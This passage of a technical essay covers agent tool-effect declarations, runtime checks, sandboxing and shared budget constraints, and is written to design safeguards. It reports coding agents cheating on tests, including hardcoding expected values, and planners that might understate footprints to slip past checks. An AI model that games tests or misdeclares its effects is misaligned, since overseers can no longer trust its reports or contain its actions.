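The last two rows are identical, yet only the address lookup conflicts with the address update. A checker would need to know which records each tool reads, which a yes-or-no label can't specify. From the labels alone, it can rule out a conflict if both tools are read-only, but it can't tell whether they conflict if either one writes.

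Idempotence and commutativity are different properties, so an idempotent tool isn't necessarily safe to reorder. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that deletion is idempotent but doesn't commute. For example, deleting a file and then creating it leaves a file, whereas the opposite order leaves none. They also note that adding one to a counter commutes with other additions even though it isn't idempotent. Whether an operation commutes depends on which operation it is paired with, so a label on a single tool can't express it.

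The labels are also only advice, and software must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the supplier. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use software could make of a flag it can't trust. In a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers now recommend using the labels for decisions such as when to ask the user for confirmation, and getting guarantees from network controls or sandboxes. They concede that a supplier can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway.

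Several proposals would add labels, mostly about trust and sensitive data, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the labels in the July revision. A company that runs both the tools and the agent could already put footprints in the protocol's custom metadata field, but off-the-shelf software wouldn't read them.

### What suppliers declare

In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov asked the 9,234 remote servers in the protocol's official registry for their lists of tools. About half replied, listing 98,291 tools in total. One publisher supplied 45% of these and set all four labels on every one, so the table gives the shares with and without that publisher's tools.

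| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four labels | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Destructive label set to yes or no, where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Destructive label set to yes, where it applies | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The destructive label has no meaning on a read-only tool, which is why so few of these labels apply. A filled-in label doesn't show that anyone thought about it. One combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all the tools, but only 7.3% of those from other publishers.

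Among tools not from the largest publisher, 47.2% have no label. A checker that follows the cautious defaults has to treat each of these as conflicting with every other tool. The census doesn't show how many labels are true, because Trofimov and Novikov read the lists without calling any tool. It also leaves out servers that didn't respond and tools that run on a user's own machine.

### Two failures that labels can't prevent

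Trofimov and Novikov also list eight ways a run can leave the wrong effects behind. Five can arise within a single subtask, as when an agent gets no confirmation of a payment and pays the invoice again. Another involves an outsider, such as a supplier who acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it. The remaining two involve a pair of subtasks.

They call one of these contaminated speculation. An agent explores two branches of a plan at once. The first branch reserves a meeting room, and the second reads the reservation and sends invitations that name the room. The agent then keeps the second branch and cancels the first, which releases the room. An arrow from the reservation to the invitations wouldn't have helped, because the two steps happened in the right order. The software has to hold the invitations back until the reservation is final, which requires information that both steps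 concern the same room.

The other is conflicting externalization, in which two coding agents start from the same version of a shared file and publish incompatible updates. Neither has seen the other's work, and the result may depend on which update arrives last. If the file keeps its old versions, someone can undo one update and redo it on top of the other. Otherwise the only remedy is to order the updates before publishing them.

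Footprints would expose both problems, because the branch that sends the invitations reads the reservation that the first branch writes, and both coding agents write to the same file. But Trofimov and Novikov found that, for each of the eight failures, the protocol's labels can't fully express the information software needs to rule it out. For two updates to one shared file, the labels show at most that the tools interact with external systems.

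### Running a tool and comparing states

If the supplier's labels are missing or doubtful, a tester can run the tool and see what changes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) did this in *CAREFUL-BENCH* for the 128 functions of a well-known test of tool use, which simulates a file system, a messaging service, a travel agency and five other services. They recorded the state before and after each call. They classed a function as a write if any successful call changed the state, and as a read otherwise. The items that changed became the write's footprint. To test for idempotence, they repeated each call and checked whether anything further changed.

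The result was 79 reads and 49 writes. Some details would be easy to get wrong by hand. For example, deleting a file was idempotent, because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but copying one was not.

One function, cd, changed only the user's current folder, a piece of hidden state that the test's own grader ignores. A comparison that also ignored it would have classed cd as a read. This would be a serious mistake if two subtasks shared a session, because one could change folders just before the other deleted "report.txt", and the second subtask would delete the wrong file. State comparison therefore works only if it records all of the state that matters. That is feasible in a simulator but much harder with a live bank, where the tester can't see every record and can't send out twenty cards as a test.

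Even in a simulator, a clean result is evidence and not proof. Kovalenko and Redchych's synthetic tests aimed for 20 successful calls per function, in addition to calls from recorded conversations. Suppose a tool has a side effect in 1% of calls. The chance that 20 random calls all miss it is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

and it takes about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Side effects aren't random either. If the bank charges a fee only for a customer's third card in a year, no number of calls will reveal the fee unless one of the test customers already has two cards.

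Comparing states before and after a call also shows only what the tool writes. The card tool reads the address but leaves it unchanged, so the comparison misses the read. To detect a read, a tester has to change one item at a time and see whether the tool behaves differently, which takes many more calls. Missing the reads is a large gap because the independence test needs them as much as the writes.

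### An audit of advertised effects

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang compared 34 tools from four agent benchmarks with the tools' documentation. They wrote a contract for each tool based on its advertised behaviour, and used software to call the tools from three of the benchmarks and test the contracts. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader.

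One tool adds data to a customer's phone plan. Its documentation requires the line to be active, but somebody had disabled that check in the code. When the software called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80. In a medical benchmark, the tool for updating patient records reports that each change was "executed successfully" but writes nothing, and the grader accepts that message as evidence of the change. An airline tool cancels reservations but never releases the seats.

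The best estimate of how common such defects are comes from the security benchmark AgentDojo. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined all 25 of its tools that change anything, and at least 5 didn't match their documentation.

None of the seven defects was an undocumented write, the kind of error that most directly makes a footprint false. Nearly all were failures to do something, which can still spoil a plan. If one subtask cancels a reservation but the tool doesn't release the seats, a second subtask that tries to rebook them will fail even though both footprints are accurate. The absence of undocumented writes is only mildly reassuring, because benchmark tools are small simulations. A real bank's systems have far more logs, fees and automatic notifications that a description could omit.

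To measure how much testing misses, Bellibatlu and colleagues also planted defects in the tools and ran their checker. In 29 of the 33 misses that they scored, the contract covered the defect but no test call triggered it, so a better contract would not have helped. Reading the code was more productive. People found seven of the eight original problems that way, and an automatic scan of the code found the eighth. Running the tools later revealed a problem that both had missed, in a calendar tool that is supposed to remove cancelled events but leaves them on the calendar. Reading the code is probably the best method when the code is available, but most remote suppliers don't provide it.

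### Checking each call as it happens

A checker can compare what an agent declares about each tool call with what the call does, instead of testing the tool in advance. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into the software that runs a coding agent. The agent can't run a command until it has given a reason and chosen one of seven types for the command. Three types are read-only, such as collecting information, and four change something, such as cleaning up temporary files. The software records the files before and after the command. If the agent declared a read-only type and a file changed, the declaration was false.

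They tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two open models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. Comparing types with effects contradicted the agent in only 3 of those 49. In 44, including those 3, the agent had admitted the cheat in its stated reason. One agent planned to use a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

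The comparison caught so little mainly because the agents usually cheated with file-editing tools. The software assigns those tools a fixed type, so the agent makes no declaration that can be checked against what the tool did. The types are also as coarse as the protocol's labels, so an agent can truthfully declare a lasting change to the project without saying which file it will change.

A designer could improve on this fairly easily. The software already records which files each command changed, so it could require a declared list of files instead of a type and compare that list with the record. It also flags any change to files the operator has protected, so if two subtasks ran side by side, the operator could protect each one's files from the other.

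Checking each call can catch rare side effects that advance testing misses because they didn't occur in the sample. The software records any side effect it can detect during the run. But it records a change only after it has happened, and it doesn't record what the command read.

### Why a command shell needs confinement

Many coding agents can run commands in a shell, the general text interface to a computer, which can list a folder, delete it or send its contents to another machine. An accurate footprint for the shell therefore has to include everything the computer can reach, so a subtask that uses the shell conflicts with every other subtask. Declaring footprints for individual commands is more precise, but a short command may start a script, and the command doesn't show what the script will write.

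Careful declarations for an agent's other tools don't solve this. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) inventoried one coding agent's 143 tools and found that the shell alone could still produce 5 of 10 kinds of effect, such as writing files and reaching the network, when every specialised tool for those effects was set aside.

The alternative is to confine each subtask so that it can't reach anything outside its declared footprint. Suppose two coding subtasks each get their own copy of the project in a sandbox without network access. Neither can read or change the other's copy, so their footprints are disjoint whatever commands they run. Combining the two copies afterwards is a separate subtask that reads both, and the checker still has to examine it.

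EPISTEME uses a sandbox of this kind to confine every lasting effect to places its software can monitor. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys similar systems. AgentBound restricts the programs that provide Model Context Protocol tools, and ceLLMate intercepts the web requests of agents that use a browser.

Confinement can go wrong when somebody translates a precise permission into a broad one. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service then correctly accepts a message to Bob. They write the condition for a faithful translation as

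α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of controls that implement it. ℰ(M(P)) contains every effect those controls allow, α rewrites these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ contains everything the policy permits. The controls allow sending the summary to Bob, but the policy does not permit it, so the condition fails. The bank would make the same mistake if it gave the address update a credential for the whole customer record.

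A sandbox on the agent's computer can't control what a remote service does once a request arrives. Booking a flight is a single call for the agent, but it may set off a dozen operations at the airline. The service therefore has to enforce the limits, for example by issuing credentials that work only for one field or one kind of request.

Confinement works well even when tools change. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins to forward data to an outside company while its name and inputs stay the same. The tool's declaration is then false, even though no one has edited it. If the tool runs in a sandbox with no network access, the forwarding fails.

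### Whether models use effect information

In one test, accurate labels did not clearly lead agents to plan more carefully. Kovalenko and Redchych added three labels (read-only, destructive and idempotent) to the descriptions of their 128 functions and ran eight models with and without the labels. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.9 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With the labels, three models made slightly fewer unrequested destructive calls and the other five made more.

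Seven of the eight were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the eighth was Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model. The prompts didn't tell the models to use the labels. Kovalenko and Redchych haven't tested a larger model or an explicit instruction, either of which might give a different result.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* had already tried training small models on correct examples generated from a simulated office, in which every tool has a declared effect and footprint. The share of office tasks that Qwen3-4B completed rose from 53% to 99%. Before training, the model deleted things, sent messages or took other irreversible steps without asking 94 times in 498 tasks. Training almost eliminated this.

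The caution didn't carry over to an online shop with unfamiliar tools. There the trained model completed more tasks than the original (83% compared with 74%), but it paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 for the original. Its training examples didn't include the declared effects, so it seems to have learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Another version, trained with the effects in the tool descriptions and some of the office tools renamed, made 19 unconfirmed calls, which isn't significantly fewer than 24.

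Training models on tools with declared effects clearly works better than displaying labels, but mostly for the tools in the training data. Both studies measured whether models ask before doing harm, not whether they use footprints to decide which subtasks can run together. Until someone shows that models do this reliably, it makes more sense for software to compare the footprints, as it does in the office simulator.

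### Honest mistakes and reasons to misstate

The false declarations so far could have been honest mistakes. For example, a developer might add a fee to the card tool and forget to update its description. All three methods help with such mistakes, because nobody is trying to hide the fee. A test call may reveal it, a record of the actual call will show it if the software can read the account, and a credential that doesn't allow charges will block it.

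A supplier may also gain from falsely labeling a tool read-only, because software may run read-only tools from trusted suppliers without asking the user. According to the protocol's maintainers, most software in practice trusts any supplier whose tools the user has installed. Rewarding a planner for speed can also encourage it to leave a shared file out of a subtask's footprint, since the subtask can then start sooner.

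Testing in advance loses most of its value against a supplier like this, because the tool can behave well whenever an account looks like a test account. If it does, more test calls only add false confidence.

Comparing declarations with effects holds up better, because the operator's software records the effects and the supplier can't edit the record. But the supplier can act where the software doesn't record, such as on its own server. The EPISTEME results are also less encouraging about catching a planner that wants to hide something. The agents themselves disclosed nearly all the cheating, in an experiment where admitting it had no consequences. In the five runs where the agent's reason didn't reveal the cheating, the comparison with effects didn't reveal it either.

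Confinement still works, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. A tool falsely labeled read-only can't delete a file it can't reach. But a dishonest supplier can still misuse any data the agent sends to its server, and the operator's only protection against that is to send less.

Someone other than the planner also has to approve the limits. If the sandbox grants whatever footprint the planner declares, the planner no longer benefits from understating its footprint, because it loses access to anything it leaves out. It may still benefit from overstating, since a larger footprint gives it more access. A larger footprint also conflicts with more subtasks and makes the planner wait, but the delay may not deter a planner that is trying to access the customer's whole record.

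## Constraints that several subtasks share

A plan can fail even when every tool matches its declaration. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer loses €900.

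The footprint test doesn't detect the problem because one booking changes the airline's records, the other changes the hotel's, and neither tool reads the customer's request, which contains the €1,500 limit. If both bookings charge the same card, the test requires one to wait for the other, but the total is still €1,600 in either order.

The argument for separate checking fails at its last premise, as it did for the two subagents with a joint budget of $1,000. Both contracts can hold, with each booking under €1,500, without guaranteeing that the parent's goal is met.

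Better contracts don't solve this. A checker that looks only at the flight should accept a €900 ticket, because it would fit the budget with a €500 hotel. A checker that looks only at the hotel should accept a €700 room, because it would fit with a €700 flight. Together, the two checkers would then accept the €1,600 trip, which is over budget. Any pair of separate checks must either allow some trips that exceed the budget or refuse some that fit it. The budget limit is a shared constraint, a rule that applies to several subtasks together and can't be checked by looking at any one of them alone.

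### Three ways to protect a budget

One repair is to add the budget's remaining balance to both footprints. Each booking then reads the balance, checks that it covers the price and subtracts the price from it. Since both bookings write the balance, they are no longer independent, and the software runs them one after the other. If the hotel goes first, €800 remains and the software refuses the €900 flight. The agent can look for a cheaper flight or cancel the room. If the flight goes first and no room costs €600 or less, the customer again has a useless ticket. The planner should therefore book whatever is refundable first.

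This repair gives up all parallelism between subtasks that spend money. Two 40-second bookings take 80 seconds, and twenty subagents that pay for model calls from one budget have to work one at a time. The repair can also miss good plans, because the agent completes the first subtask without knowing what the second will need. If it buys the €900 flight first, it can't afford the €700 hotel, although an €800 flight would have left exactly enough.

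Quotas let the subtasks run in parallel. If the planner allows €800 for the flight and €700 for the hotel, each booking can check its own price, and meeting both limits keeps the total within €1,500. In the example, the agent books the hotel, finds the flight too expensive and cancels the room. But these quotas also rule out a €900 flight with a €500 hotel, which would total €1,400. Any other division of the budget also rules out some affordable trip. With €900 for the flight and €600 for the hotel, the agent would buy the ticket and then find no room within its quota.

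Several agent systems now use quotas. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands over work gives the receiving agent an allowance and loses the same amount from its own, so the two can't spend it twice. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by granting one. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) applies a similar rule throughout a hierarchy, where a parent's own cost plus its children's budgets must fit within the parent's budget. If every parent follows this rule and every agent stays within its budget, the whole tree can't spend more than the root's budget. Software can check the division before any model call, whereas *Agent Contracts* (2026) enforces its limits during the run.

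The remaining repair is a ledger, a single component that holds the total budget and rejects any purchase that would exceed it. The agents can search for flights and hotels in parallel and wait only for the ledger's approval. The ledger accepts any combination within the budget, including the €900 flight with the €500 hotel. But it handles purchases in the order they arrive, so an early expensive purchase can block a better combination.

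A ledger also doesn't prevent the trip from failing if the flight request arrives first. It approves the €900 flight and refuses the €700 hotel, so the customer has a ticket but no hotel. To avoid this, the agent needs both prices before it buys anything. Trofimov and Novikov suggest read-only quotes, or holds that expire if nobody confirms them. With quotes of €900 and €700, the ledger can reject the combination before the agent spends any money. A hold also protects the agent from a price rise between the quote and the purchase, but some suppliers offer neither quotes nor holds.

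### The same budget under a lock and under quotas

A ledger's check and reservation must form one uninterruptible step. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested what happens when they don't, by running three subagents in parallel that each made one model call. The software estimated that a call would use 31 units, but it used 23.

| Arrangement | Cap | Subagents allowed to run | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
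| Shared total, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared total, with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Equal quotas | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal quotas | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three subagents saw the full 60 units before any recorded its spending. With the lock, the first subagent reserved 31, which left too little for another reservation. Quotas of 20 were too small for any subagent, but with a cap of 100, each had a quota of 33 and all three could run. Every arrangement gave the same result in all 30 trials. Khan had set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the trials show how the mechanisms work but don't measure how often agents overspend.

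If the subagents run in sequence with the same numbers, the software returns the 8 unused units after the first call, so 37 remain and the second subagent can reserve its 31. After the second call only 14 remain, and the software refuses the third. So with a cap of 60, running in order completes two calls, the locked total completes one and quotas complete none. A refused subagent could also wait and retry its reservation in the ledger, which would recover the second call but lose some parallelism.

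The unlocked version is a common mistake. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, and 11 of them have this pattern. He wrote his quota system in Rust, whose compiler rejects any program that uses a budget again after dividing it, so a programmer can't make the mistake by accident.

### Coordinating only when the budget is tight

Prices are often uncertain when an agent plans, which makes a budget harder to divide. Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, studied travel plans made by three existing programs, one for activities, one for flights and hotels, and one for packing. They tested 88 trips at budgets from 0.7 to 2 times the smallest workable amount. They counted a plan as within budget if it had at least a 90% chance of costing no more than the limit.

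Running the programs one after another, with no check on the total, broke a shared limit in 20.7% of the budgeted requests that had a workable plan. The rate was 67% at the smallest workable budget and 4.5% at 1.25 times that amount.

Giving each kind of cost its own 90% safety margin prevented overspending, but the software produced a plan for only 30% of requests, compared with 60% when it applied one 90% test to the total. Separate margins are too cautious because the prices seldom all come out high together. Still, some prices do rise together, since flights and hotels both become more expensive when demand is high. When the software treated prices as unrelated, 92% of its plans failed the budget test.

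Dev and colleagues therefore estimate the total before they decide how to plan. If the total is likely enough to fit the budget, the programs work separately. Otherwise the software plans the activities, flights and hotels together, and packing afterwards because it costs nothing. It then tests the plan on a new set of simulated prices.

All of the resulting plans passed an independent simulation, and the system found a plan in every case where an exhaustive search found one. It made 54% as many calls to the programs as a system that always planned everything jointly. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, working as agents with the same programs as tools, exceeded the budget in 15% to 30% of cases, usually slightly.

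This is a good way to avoid unnecessary coordination, but it depends on an accurate model of prices. When Dev and colleagues made prices vary 25% more widely than the model assumed, only 0.7% of the plans still met the 90% standard. A ledger that approves purchases at their actual prices doesn't have this weakness, but it may refuse a purchase late in the trip.

### When it is enough for each pair to agree

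Subtasks can also share constraints that are not totals, as when two of them have to agree on a date or a file format. Agreement between every pair of subtasks sometimes guarantees that the whole plan is consistent. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) explains when it does, using a theorem that database researchers proved in the early 1980s.

Suppose each subagent has a view of the plan, consisting of some items and the combinations of values it would accept for them. Two views agree if they allow the same combinations of values for the items they share. A checker can try to connect the views into a tree. The tree is a join tree if, whenever two views contain the same item, every view on the path between them contains it too. If a join tree exists and every pair of views agrees, some choice of values satisfies every view.

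Suppose three colleagues, Ann, Ben and Cara, can each fly on Friday or Saturday. One subagent must put Ann and Ben on the same day, and another must put Ben and Cara on the same day. The subagents' views form a join tree with one connection, through Ben. If the checker chooses Friday for Ann and Ben, it can choose Friday for Cara too, because the second view also allows Friday for Ben. In a larger join tree, the checker works outwards in the same way. Anything a new view shares with the views already covered is also in the neighbour it connects to, so the new view only has to agree with that neighbour.

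A third subagent must now put Ann and Cara on different days so that one of them is always in the office. Each view still allows either day for each person, so every pair of views agrees. Any two of the rules can hold together, but all three can't, because the first two put Ann and Cara on the same day. The views now form a loop, because the third view shares Ann with one view and Cara with another, and neither of those contains both people.

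Comparing the days each subagent had picked would reveal the conflict, because at least two of them would disagree about somebody. Heng points out that agents usually exchange plans and requirements instead, and by the time they compare bookings, one of them may have bought a ticket.

Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose ten people form a ring, with a rule for each pair of neighbours. In nine of the pairs, the two people must travel on the same day, and in the tenth they must travel on different days. Any nine of these rules can hold together, but all ten can't. For any fixed group size, a longer ring can contain a conflict that the checker misses.

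Checking the whole ring is still quick. The checker assigns Friday to one person, follows the rules around the ring and sees whether the last rule holds. For networks of same-or-different rules, this takes time proportional to the number of people and rules. Finding the fewest rules to change is much harder. Heng shows that it is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. It is therefore better to find conflicts before anyone acts than to repair them afterwards.

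The theorem also assumes that every rule is in some view. In the trip example, the flight and hotel subtasks share no items, so they agree trivially, but neither view contains the €1,500 limit. A ledger adds a view that holds both prices and the limit. The views then form a tree with the ledger in the middle, and each booking has to agree only with the ledger. An orchestrating agent can do the same for the three colleagues if it holds all three dates and all three rules, but not if it receives only summaries.

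### Two experiments with teams of agents

Heng tested the budget problem on a task in which a planner, an executor and a verifier were allowed 20 commands in total. With no control on the count, the team exceeded the limit in all 5 runs, using 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded the limit in 4 of 5 runs, although the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29. Another five runs with a live counter gave the same result. When the software refused the 21st command, the team stayed within the limit in all 5 runs.

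That last result was certain in advance, because the software blocks every command after the 20th. The more informative result is that the refusals didn't seem to hurt the work. The average progress score was 0.874 with enforcement and 0.860 without any control on the count. Quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also kept runs within the limit, with an average score of 0.960, but these runs left out a requirement that applied to the ledger runs, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

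The experiment used one task and one model, with five runs per arrangement, so it can't establish how often teams overspend elsewhere. It does show that telling agents about a limit doesn't reliably enforce it. A ledger can also fail if it counts the wrong thing, as Heng's did in an earlier set of runs, where teams used between 22 and 67 commands.

The other experiment concerned ontologies, which are structured lists of the concepts in a field. To merge several, an agent has to decide which concepts match. Suppose it links "Author" in one ontology to a concept in a second, that concept to one in a third, and that one to "Author of paper" in the first. Each link may look reasonable, but together they treat two separate concepts in the first ontology as the same.

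Heng built 40 merging tasks from real data that contained a possible conflict of this kind. A single agent that saw all the proposed links resolved every conflict. When separate model calls each handled one pair of ontologies, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 merged results. All nine were found by checking the whole network, but none by checking each pair.

The repair was clumsy, however. The software asked for a correction from every call whose link was part of a conflict, and each call dropped its own link. This removed 47 links to fix nine conflicts, and average accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.774. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 38% for the conflict rate. Heng had chosen tasks where a conflict was possible, so the rate in ordinary merging may be lower. But such conflicts also occur outside the experiment. Among 45 published sets of links from 2018 to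 2024, 23 contained one that no pairwise check could find.

### Rules that split and rules that don't

Before dividing the work, a planner needs to know which rules it can give to individual subtasks. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact condition for databases. Two copies of the same valid data change separately, each still obeying the rule. If merging them always gives valid data, each copy can enforce the rule without communicating with the other. If some merge can break the rule, no system can guarantee it without coordination, unless the system refuses changes that look valid or never merges the copies.

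Rules about a single record can be checked separately in each subtask. Suppose every customer record must contain a surname. If the merged data included a record without one, that record would already have broken the rule in the copy it came from. Rules that a record must refer to an existing record can also be checked separately if subtasks only add data. Two subtasks can each add an employee to an existing department, and merging their work won't remove the department. This no longer holds if another subtask can delete departments, so a checker has to examine the permitted actions as well as the rule.

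A uniqueness constraint can't be split among subtasks that choose the values themselves. One subtask can give Stan employee number 5 while another gives Mary the same number, and each subtask's copy of the data is valid until the copies are merged. An upper limit on a total can't be split either if several subtasks can add to the total, which is why the €1,500 budget caused trouble. A lower limit on the same total could be split, because additions can't violate it.

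Safety rules about sequences of actions are constraints that several subtasks can share, because steps that a checker judges harmless one at a time may break a rule together.

A designer can sometimes replace a rule that can't be divided among subtasks with a stricter one that can. For example, if two subtasks assign employee numbers, one can use only even numbers and the other only odd ones. This restriction does almost no harm, because any unused number will do. Dividing a travel budget does more harm, because a flight has a particular price and the hotel's unused share can't help pay for it. Quotas therefore suit resources that are plentiful or interchangeable, and a ledger is usually better for a tight budget.

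Coordination also affects the speed of databases and agents differently. In a test by Bailis and colleagues, eight servers handled more than 12 million simple transactions a second without coordination, but only about 1.1 million with locks. The time a ledger takes to add two prices hardly slows an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply, as long as no other agent holds the lock while deciding what to buy.
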